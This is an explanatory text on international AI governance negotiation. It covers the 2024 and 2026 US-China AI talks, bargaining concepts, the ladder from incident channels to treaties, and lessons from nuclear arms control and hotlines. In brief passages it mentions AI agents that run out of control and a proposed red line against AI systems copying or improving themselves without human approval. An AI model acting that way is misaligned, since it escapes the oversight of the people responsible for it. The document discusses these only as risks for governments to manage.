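# Negotiation practice in international AI governance

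## What states negotiate about AI, and the basic ideas of bargaining

International AI governance covers the rules, agreements and standing bodies that governments use to try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Little of it is binding so far. Governments are still working out who should talk to whom, which systems to discuss, and what each government would have to give up and get in return.

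Much of the negotiation concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of ability any developer has reached. Writers on regulation usually add that such a model could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe risk to public safety, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses the term in that sense. Governments have not yet agreed on a definition. Before the first AI talks between China and the Trump administration, the consultant Paul Triolo expected officials to try to agree on "basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model" (quoted in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Washington Examiner).

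### Why governments talk about AI at all

States negotiate about AI partly because its harms can cross borders. A criminal group in one country can use a model built in a second to attack hospitals or banks in a third, and a government may mistake a malfunction in another country's AI system for a deliberate attack. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint, said Washington and Beijing both want to be able to "manage a cross-border crisis effectively". Officials cited in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traced the revival of US-China contacts that spring to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic.

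States also negotiate about military uses of AI. Governments worry about software that recommends or carries out attacks faster than an officer can check them. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

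States also fear falling behind. Two governments may both prefer slowing down together to racing, but each does worst if it slows down alone, so neither wants to go first. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, found leaders of great powers reasoning that whoever lags in AI will soon lose rank, so nobody can risk being cautious. Negotiation can help because it lets a government make its restraint conditional on the other's.

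James Lewis, in an essay for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, called demands for an international AI agreement premature. He argued that the parties to any agreement must see the same danger and agree that it needs joint action, and he thought neither China nor Russia was ready for serious discussion. He wrote before the 2026 talks, and China, at least, has since begun to negotiate. That does not settle his other doubt, that China seems to believe it can manage the risks without pausing development.

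### The main forums

| Forum | Members | Type of output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China talks | Two governments | Exchange of views; a channel for incidents; leaders' statements | Dialogue set up in September 2026; leaders due to meet again in mid-December |
| UN autonomous-weapons talks | States in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Possible international rules, by consensus | No treaty text agreed |
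| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | Scientific reports; non-binding discussion | General Assembly created both in August 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, including the EU and the United States | Binding treaty | One ratification; not in force in late October 2026 |
| AI summits | Invited governments, with companies attending | Voluntary declarations | Four main summits held, 2023 to 2026 |

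Lewis argues that every extra participant makes a meaningful agreement harder to reach, and that the UN is therefore the wrong place to begin. But he also says an agreement without China is of limited value. China, one of the two leading AI powers, has not signed the only binding treaty in the table, and the forum that includes both powers has so far produced no binding text.

### Dialogue and negotiation

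People use "dialogue" and "negotiation" loosely, but it helps to distinguish them. A dialogue is a regular official exchange of views or information in which neither side owes the other anything in return. In a negotiation, what each side commits to depends on what the other commits to.

By that test, the US-China talks are a dialogue. Neither government promised to build, test or withhold anything. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council's version of the same sentence uses "AI".

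A dialogue can still be worth having. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials say that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. But a dialogue can also continue for a long time without leading to anything more. The first official US-China AI dialogue took place in Geneva in May 2024, and a year later Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results modest.

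### Positions and interests

*Getting to Yes* (1981), by Roger Fisher and William Ury, distinguishes a party's position, which is what it demands, from its interests, which are its reasons for the demand. Most negotiation courses now start from this distinction. The book's best-known diplomatic example is the Sinai peninsula, which Israel captured from Egypt in 1967. Egypt demanded all of it back and Israel insisted on keeping part, so no way of dividing the land satisfied both. But Egypt cared about sovereignty, and Israel cared about keeping tanks away from its border. The settlement met both interests by returning the whole peninsula to Egypt and demilitarizing large parts of it.

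The positions states announce in AI talks can make agreement look hopeless. At the White House in September 2026, Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Yet officials from both countries had just been discussing guardrails, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted those discussions with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. A president who refuses "curbs" may still want a warning when a Chinese model runs out of control.

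States can reach a workable deal even when their interests differ. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the 2024 round of AI talks mainly as another way to support stable relations, while Washington treated it as a specialist channel for managing security risks. The same meeting could serve both aims. But some interests are hostile. Lewis warns that China might enter talks to slow the United States down. As a precedent, he cites conventional arms talks in which China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. He gives no example from AI.

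### When a deal is possible

Fisher and Ury's other lasting idea is that a party should judge an offer against the best it could do if the talks failed. They called that fallback the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" (BATNA), or more plainly, the no-deal alternative. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to its no-deal alternative, and if there are no such deals, negotiating skill will not help.

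Here is a small case with invented numbers. States A and B consider a joint testing rule: before a developer in either country releases a frontier model, testers from both sides examine it, and the developer waits *d* days for the result. (Gilad Abiri proposed a nearby subject for the real talks in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026): what developers must do before they release a system.) A has the better models. A longer wait eats into A's lead and gives B time to catch up, so the two governments value the rule like this:

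- to A, the rule is worth 70 − *d*
- to B, the rule is worth 20 + *d*

Without a rule, A expects an outcome worth 40 points and B expects one worth 30. A therefore gains from any wait shorter than 30 days, and B gains from any wait longer than 10, so the bargaining range is between 10 and 30 days. At 20 days, A gets 50 points and B gets 40, which is 10 more than each expects without a deal. A will still argue for 11 days and B for 29.

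Now suppose A's leaders come to expect a much larger lead if they carry on alone, which raises A's no-deal alternative from 40 to 65. A will now accept only waits under 5 days, while B still wants more than 10, so there is no longer a range of waits that both would accept, even though testing is as useful as before. The rule's values to A and B always add up to 90, whatever the wait, so a range can exist only if the two no-deal alternatives add up to less than 90. The change in A's expectations raised that total from 70 to 95.

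B's figure stayed at 30 in that example. If B also believed that A was about to pull ahead, B's estimate of its prospects without a deal would fall too, say to 10. B would then accept a wait of any length, and a wait of under 5 days would suit both. The deal in this example therefore fails because A expects a larger lead and B does not; the larger lead alone would not prevent a deal. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon made a similar argument about war, that bargaining can fail because each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it. Unreleased models are private information of this kind.

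The real talks are somewhat similar. After the November leaders' meeting, Bessent said Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", AsiaOne reported. By the reasoning above, whether Beijing shares that estimate may matter as much for a deal as whether it is correct. Governments also try to change how each side would fare without a deal. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, which made having no deal look worse for Beijing and, if the controls work, better for Washington. This strengthens Washington's bargaining position, but it may also give Washington less reason to want an agreement.

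Real governments do not carry a single number around, of course. Ministries disagree, and each side hides what it would settle for.

### From a channel to a treaty

Once two states find terms they both like, they have to decide how firmly to promise them. The usual forms make a rough ladder.

The least demanding agreement is an incident channel, a line by which one government warns another of a serious AI incident. It does not limit either side's technology. Washington and Beijing agreed to create one in September 2026, but public statements in mid-November still did not make clear who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

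A parallel declaration goes one step further, with each side affirming the same restraint without making it depend on the other's. In Lima in late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 dialogue began, counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to then. It marked a real change in China's stated view, since a US official had said in June 2024 that China rejected such limits during the Geneva talks (The Washington Times, 2024). Still, a declaration like this doesn't require either side to prove anything. The 2026 understanding on military decisions has the same weakness. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither government had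 explained how it would work.

A political declaration is a text that a group of governments adopts together and that has no legal force. The first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, ended with a declaration supported by the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China. A government that ignores such a declaration risks its reputation but little else.

A binding treaty creates obligations under international law only for states that ratify it, which means formally confirming their consent after any approval their own law requires. Signing comes earlier and commits a state to much less. A treaty can have far more signatories than ratifications. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its AI convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories in June. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention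 on Artificial Intelligence* shows that only the EU had ratified it by late October. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

A legally binding agreement is not necessarily stricter than a non-binding one. The Missile Technology Control Regime, under which a group of states restricts missile exports, is a non-binding political arrangement, yet it sets exact figures for payload and range. The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding but consists largely of general principles.

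### Why nuclear weapons come up so often

Writers on international AI agreements draw on nuclear history more than on any other precedent, especially when they discuss catastrophic risk and security. Hatz bases this claim on wider reviews of governance proposals. She also reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, but she searched specifically for such works, so their number is not evidence that the comparison is the most common one.

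The comparison between AI and nuclear technology is attractive because both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and prompt talk of global harm. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing also resembles the one between Washington and Moscow. Nuclear strategists developed a detailed vocabulary for deterrence, stability and arms control, and Hatz argues that this vocabulary is useful even where the two cases differ, because it helps people say exactly how they differ.

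The works she reviewed contain many cautions about comparing AI with nuclear weapons. AI is largely software, which inspectors cannot count as they count warheads, and it changes faster than institutions do. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from early on. No event has produced agreement about the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Some of the historians add that because there was only one nuclear age, nobody can know which of its outcomes were luck. Lewis argues more bluntly that AI is not a weapon and that states might do better to amend existing non-proliferation agreements.

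Failures may be the most useful part of the record. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the teams in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In bargaining terms, the Soviet Union's alternative to a deal was to build its own bomb, which it did by 1949, and the plan offered it less than that. The same team argues that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar basis for a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what stability in AI would mean.

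## Setting the agenda and choosing the delegations

Before two governments can bargain over a testing rule or a warning line, they have to agree to meet. Then they choose the subjects, the name of the talks, the rank of the people who lead them and the experts who attend. These choices limit what the delegations can later agree to, because nobody can trade a concession on a subject that is off the agenda, and an official cannot promise what another ministry controls.

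Washington and Beijing have now set up AI talks twice, in 2024 and in 2026, with quite different people in charge.

### Geneva, May 2024

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side at the first official dialogue, in Geneva. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted from AI risks towards politics and trade.

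Asia Society agrees about who led the delegations but says technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva, and describes the American side too as generalist. The disagreement is partly about who counts as an expert. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, unlike officials on a regional desk, but neither ran an organisation that tests models. It is likely that the Americans knew the subject better than their counterparts, and that neither side's leaders could have settled a question about how to evaluate a model.

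The channel did not survive the change of American president in 2025. Asia Society blames the staffing, because no institution with technical capacity and authority over frontier models backed the talks. That may be right, though a new administration could also have dropped a better-staffed channel.

### The 2026 talks

| Date (2026) | Place | What happened on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 13–15 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue |
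| September 20 | New York | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first AI talks, during a trade round |
| Late September | Washington | The leaders established the dialogue and agreed on an incident channel |
| November 19 | Shenzhen | The leaders discussed AI; American and Chinese accounts differ |
| Mid-December | Miami | The leaders plan to meet at the G20 summit |

Beijing and Washington differed in how they presented their decision to hold AI talks. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the May summit, while Washington issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society, although Bessent spoke about it in public. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar split across the whole summit, with Washington advertising deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". The newsletter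 aisafetychina reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that Bessent thought the AI talks could start within four to eight weeks. The talks took about eighteen weeks to start.

Most of what the public knows about the agenda comes from Bessent. In May he described talks on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal groups. By September he had added the subject of AI agents that run out of control, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. In a speech on November 10 he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

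China published no list of its own. Its ambassador in Washington had hinted at a wider agenda before the May summit, saying the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". But Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, observed in early September that China had still not stated clear objectives, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed items. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the criticism comes from someone close to the Chinese debate. Letting the other side write the agenda makes its priorities the starting point, but it also means a government can't be seen to fail to win something it had publicly asked for.

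MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, who sits on the Communist Party's top committee. But He Lifeng led the September talks for China and Scott Bessent for the United States, according to a Chinese state television report relayed by Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). They met during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, and China's commerce ministry announced the result (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

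This arrangement gave the AI talks leaders with real authority and a channel that was already working, but it also put trade officials in charge of a conversation that had unintentionally drifted to trade in Geneva. Asia Society notes that the Treasury has never had a major role in AI policy in Washington and that Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate all the agencies that wanted to take part.

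*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China kept using "AI", and a few days later the headline of Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) still described a dialogue "on AI". The difference is harmless in conversation but could matter in a written agreement, because specialists use "superintelligence" for systems that surpass people in nearly every field. If a future text restricted "super intelligence", one government could argue that the restriction did not cover ordinary AI.

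### Did the Dialogue meet in November?

The White House had promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government had promised it "in November". After New York, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to attend the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The two presidents met there on November 19 for about an hour.

There is public evidence of the leaders' conversation, but none that the Super Intelligence Dialogue held a session. Bessent spoke afterwards about what the presidents had agreed. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions no session either, and on November 24 a caption in Caixin still described the next round as set for November. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade,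 which the two governments created in the same series of summits, had met by video on November 13 and that its farm working group would follow, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI dialogue may have met quietly.

Accounts of that conversation also differ. AsiaOne reported that Bessent described an agreement on keeping humans involved in military decisions. Trump spoke to NBC about minimum guardrails but said he and Xi had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua reported that Xi called on both countries to communicate more about AI's security risks and to keep AI under human control. Its report does not mention an agreement on AI or the use of AI in military decisions.

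These accounts can all be true. Xi had used almost the same words about human control before an international audience at a conference in Shanghai in July. He may therefore have repeated a general Chinese position, which Bessent then described as a bilateral agreement on military AI. Until Beijing describes the commitment in its own words, Washington will find it hard to complain that China has broken it.

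The December meeting in Miami may not settle this. Reuters expected the meeting to deal with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which Ng says runs until January 10, 2027. Both topics will leave the leaders less time for AI.

### The gap between expertise and authority

Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution that could supply the right delegates, even if both wanted to send them. It calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the officials who know how to test frontier models and the officials with power over what happens to those models are mostly different people.

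The largest pool of testing expertise in Washington is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let it examine their advanced models, but they do so voluntarily, and CAISI cannot stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations for the time being.

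Other American agencies each have part of what a delegation would need. The National Security Agency has technical skill and great influence, but Beijing could hardly treat an intelligence agency as an ordinary partner for sharing test methods. The National Cyber Director's office wanted to lead on frontier models, although its job is to coordinate cyber defence. The State Department's arms control bureau knows about escalation and deterrence, but much of the agenda concerns commercial products. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have run secret tests since April 2024 to check whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons. Asia Society thinks such weapons could be an easier first subject than cyberattacks, since neither government wants knowledge of them to spread.

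An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 began to connect some of these agencies. It asks developers, who can refuse, to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, so that agencies can test the models' cyber abilities on a classified benchmark. The benchmark's secrecy complicates the talks with China, because American officials may not be allowed to tell their counterparts how the test works or what result would cause alarm.

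China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator, security services, army, and ministries of industry, science and foreign affairs can all claim some responsibility for AI, and a newer network of technical institutions works on AI safety. According to Asia Society, none of these bodies has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

Xiao uses the same phrase for a gap that reorganizing ministries would not close. She points out that much of the best knowledge about frontier AI is in companies, universities and specialist safety groups, while governments have the authority to make policy and handle a crisis. A delegation of only officials could therefore have the right ranks but not know what the newest models can do. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend pairing senior officials with technical experts from government agencies. That would have helped in Geneva, but it would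 still exclude the companies.

### Should the talks be a negotiation?

The right delegation depends partly on whether the talks should stay a dialogue or become a negotiation, and here the experts disagree.

In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander argued for a modest agenda. Specialists from the US and Chinese governments would meet regularly to compare methods for a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with building weapons of mass destruction, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to stop releasing its models openly. MacCarthy and Schonander reasoned that China would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry, and that Washington itself encourages open models.

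This plan needs little trust and fits the text both governments adopted in September, but it has two weaknesses. Test methods are not always safe to share, because a good test of a model's hacking ability can reveal how the test's designers would attack. Also, some precautions are attractive only if the other side takes them too. A government that fears losing its lead will not delay a model just because Chinese officials have shown it a better test. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and release restrictions might come later, once the two sides trust each other more. But more than two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the next official talks, so a slow process can easily stop before it gets that far.

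MacCarthy and Schonander cite with approval a proposal by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for "parallel" discussions and actions. As in a parallel declaration, neither side's step depends on the other's. This works for steps that a government would take even if its rival did not, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Biden and Xi governments negotiated only the timing and setting of their 2024 announcement on that subject, not the policy. The approach is harder to apply to a step such as holding back a profitable model for several months.

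That harder case needs something like the approach of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official. He wants the talks to aim for agreements that would probably put some constraints on China's AI development, along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". His proposal directly addresses the fear of falling behind, but it would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept it. McGuire favours tighter export controls and wants to keep them out of the AI talks, so China would be accepting limits on its models while its main complaint stayed off the agenda. Washington may be just as reluctant. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology, BigGo Finance reported.

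The consultant Paul Triolo expects a "crisis management mechanism", something between exchange and arms control, with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and autonomous military escalation. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was too ambitious for the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed on an incident channel, so at least part of Triolo's idea was achievable. They have still not agreed on red lines, and Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

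Chinese experts have their own conditions, though they do not speak for their government. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. She also wants a narrow list of high-risk subjects and a place for developing countries in AI governance. A two-country dialogue cannot meet that last condition by itself, though it could report its results to a wider forum. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would build on the 2024 nuclear understanding by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out more detailed controls. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the two sides would need to agree on red lines instead, a position close to Triolo's.

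The sharpest conflict with the American proposals is over export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with McGuire about much else, but all three want to treat export controls as a separate issue, which many Chinese commentators do not accept. A week before Shenzhen, a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), complained that Washington was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Xiao had asked both governments to avoid imposing new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

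This condition was tested in November, when Washington announced its new chip restrictions three days before the leaders met. Xi kept the appointment and went to the airport to welcome Trump, so Beijing will evidently hold a leaders' meeting under these circumstances. It may be less willing to send its engineers to a working session. If the Dialogue really did not meet that month, the chip rules are one possible reason, though neither government has given an explanation.

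Considering each measure separately resolves much of this dispute. Officials can exchange test methods without bargaining, and they can jointly announce steps that both governments already intend to take. But if a precaution would make a country lose its lead, its government will want something in return, and the delegations will need people with the authority to make a trade.

### Delegations and a back channel in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks

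The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the first US-Soviet negotiations to limit long-range nuclear weapons, took more than two years to arrange. President Johnson pressed the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on missile defences in June 1967, and a year later the two governments announced that they would hold talks. Johnson called off the opening after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The delegations met in Helsinki in November 1969 and spent their first session exploring each other's views and drawing up a work programme.

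Soviet and American negotiators disagreed about the word "strategic" in the title of their arms talks. The Soviets wanted it to cover any weapon that could hit the other country's territory, which would have included American aircraft based in Europe. The Americans wanted to count only weapons of intercontinental range. A large part of a dispute can be about what a term in the negotiation's name covers, and this may also happen with "super intelligence".

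Gerard Smith, head of the US arms control agency, led a delegation with several kinds of expertise. Paul Nitze came from the Defense Department and General Royal Allison from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Harold Brown was a physicist and a former Air Force secretary, and Llewellyn Thompson had been ambassador in Moscow. Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet team, which included General Nikolai Ogarkov and the scientist Alexander Shchukin.

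The Soviet delegation included both soldiers and diplomats, but the soldiers kept military information from the diplomats, who knew less about the arsenal they were negotiating to limit than the Americans did. John Newhouse recounts in *Cold Dawn* (1973) that Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans not to discuss the details of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians.

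Meanwhile Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was negotiating privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. By early 1971 the delegations were stuck, because Moscow wanted to limit missile defences first and Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles as well. Kissinger and Dobrynin worked out a compromise that covered defences and some offensive weapons. Smith learned of it only shortly before the two governments announced it in May 1971.

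Kissinger could move quickly because he spoke for the president and did not have to win over each department. But his speed also meant that he did not settle in the private talks whether the offensive limits would cover missiles on submarines, and the Americans later had to reopen the question. Smith's memoir, *Doubletalk* (1980), is largely a complaint about being bypassed.

Bessent and He look more like Kissinger and Dobrynin than like Smith and Semenov, because they have access to their presidents and do not specialise in AI. That may be a sensible way to start. But when Kissinger reached his compromise, two expert delegations were already at work and could turn it into treaty language. There is no sign yet of such teams behind the AI talks. The AI talks are also harder to staff than SALT was, because the people who understood the weapons discussed at SALT worked for the two governments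 or advised them.

### What Track 2 talks have contributed

Unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track 2 talks, can bring in some of the missing knowledge. Experts from different countries meet without government authority and often tell officials what they learned. During the Cold War, American scientists used such meetings to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences could speed up the arms race. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits these contacts with helping to change Soviet policy before the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Their influence is hard to judge, since Moscow also had doubts about the cost and performance of its own system.

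The Brookings Institution and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua began a Track 2 dialogue on AI in 2019, and its participants produced a glossary of AI terms in both languages. Such a glossary is useful preparation for governments that have not agreed on what a frontier model is. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between prominent Chinese and Western scientists, went further and proposed red lines at their Beijing meeting in March 2024. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

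Xiao says these expert meetings already address many of the technical questions about misuse by criminals and terrorists, and that the main obstacles to official progress are political. If so, Track 2 talks have already drafted much of an agenda that governments could use. There is less evidence that the talks have changed what governments do. Experts had discussed human control of nuclear weapons before Biden and Xi endorsed it in 2024, but both governments had their own reasons to want it.

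Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to work together directly. She wants them to be able to meet online or in third countries without worrying that a frank technical discussion will make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers.

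## Exchanging information and warning of incidents

Governments have three established ways of passing facts to a rival. In a routine data exchange, each side hands over agreed information on a schedule. A notification reports a single event, such as a planned missile test or a recent malfunction. In a crisis call, leaders or senior officials explain their intentions while the crisis is still unfolding. Diplomats class all three as confidence-building measures, modest steps meant to reduce misunderstanding rather than to limit capabilities.

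| | Routine data exchange | Notification | Crisis call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends what | Ministries or armed forces send inventories, test methods or lists of contacts | A duty office reports one planned or unexpected event | A leader, minister or commander explains intentions |
| Format | Database or report with agreed fields | Short written form, agreed in advance | Written message or conversation |
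| Speed | Every six months or every year | Hours or days before a planned event; at once after an accident | Minutes to hours |
| What the receiver may do | Compare it with its own intelligence, usually without publishing it | Warn its own forces or operators and ask questions | Hold back a response, answer, or ignore it |

A channel designed for one of these purposes may work badly for another. When the United States and Russia agreed on measures for cyber incidents in June 2013, they set up a separate channel for each purpose. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malicious software, a pair of duty offices would handle formal notices, and a telephone line would connect a White House official with the Russian Security Council.

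### New START and the risk reduction centres

Russia and the United States exchanged unusually detailed data under New START, a treaty that limited each of them to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Every six months they gave each other a database showing the numbers and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers. Between updates they reported changes, usually within five days. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads.

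Inspectors could check what they saw against the database, and the notifications kept it up to date. By early 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections, according to the State Department.

Most of the notifications went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988 and also began handling cyber notices in 2013. Officers staff the centers day and night. The messages follow agreed forms, so the officer on duty can translate them quickly and tell what kind of event each one describes.

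The pandemic stopped the inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped supplying data. The United States then withheld its own data. The treaty expired in February 2026.

But notifications of missile launches continued. Under a separate 1988 agreement, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep doing so. In November 2024, Russia even used the risk reduction channel to warn the United States about half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

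Russia had an obvious reason to keep sending launch notices, which protect the sender by reducing the risk that another country will mistake a missile launch for the start of a nuclear war. New START's database, by contrast, mostly helped the receiver. This is only one case, but it suggests that countries in a dispute would be more likely to keep sending messages such as "our AI system has malfunctioned and this is not an attack" than to keep exchanging lists of what their models can do.

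A notice also has to reach the people who monitor for threats. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket, and officers brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

### Hotlines, answered and unanswered

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American staff needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a runner, and Ambassador Dobrynin recalled that embassy staff could only pray he would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

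The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters, and each side wrote in its own language. They exchanged about 20 messages during the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Premier Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the planes were on their way to strike Egypt.

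The United States and China have set up similar links: a presidential line in 1998, a Defence Telephone Link between their militaries in 2008 and a cybercrime hotline in 2016. The record of use is poor, though accounts of it differ. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a July 2026 draft from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), write that calls on the presidential line went unanswered in 1999 and 2001. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, write that President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999. They add that when an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. On either account, American officials could not get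 through in the first hours, when they most needed to.

Another problem with the defence line is that, according to Elmgren and Koh, a caller must give 48 hours' notice, which limits its use in an emergency. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call on the line from the American defence secretary. The line did work in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not about to start a conflict before the election. Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to unofficial contacts, who had told the Pentagon that Beijing was worried.

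Freeman and McFarland offer several reasons why Beijing negotiates hotlines and then doesn't answer them. Chinese leaders regard hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders" because they make it safer for the United States to operate close to China's coast, where Beijing would rather it didn't. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage. And Chinese officials below the top level can't speak to a foreign government until the leadership has decided on a response, which may take days.

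The complaint about seatbelts applies poorly to much of what an AI channel would carry, because a warning about a criminal group or a runaway program does not make an American patrol safer. But waiting for the leadership would slow down an AI message as much as any other. Freeman and McFarland pass on Ruhl's suggestion of a text line that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. This might help, because a duty officer in Beijing could confirm receipt without committing anyone.

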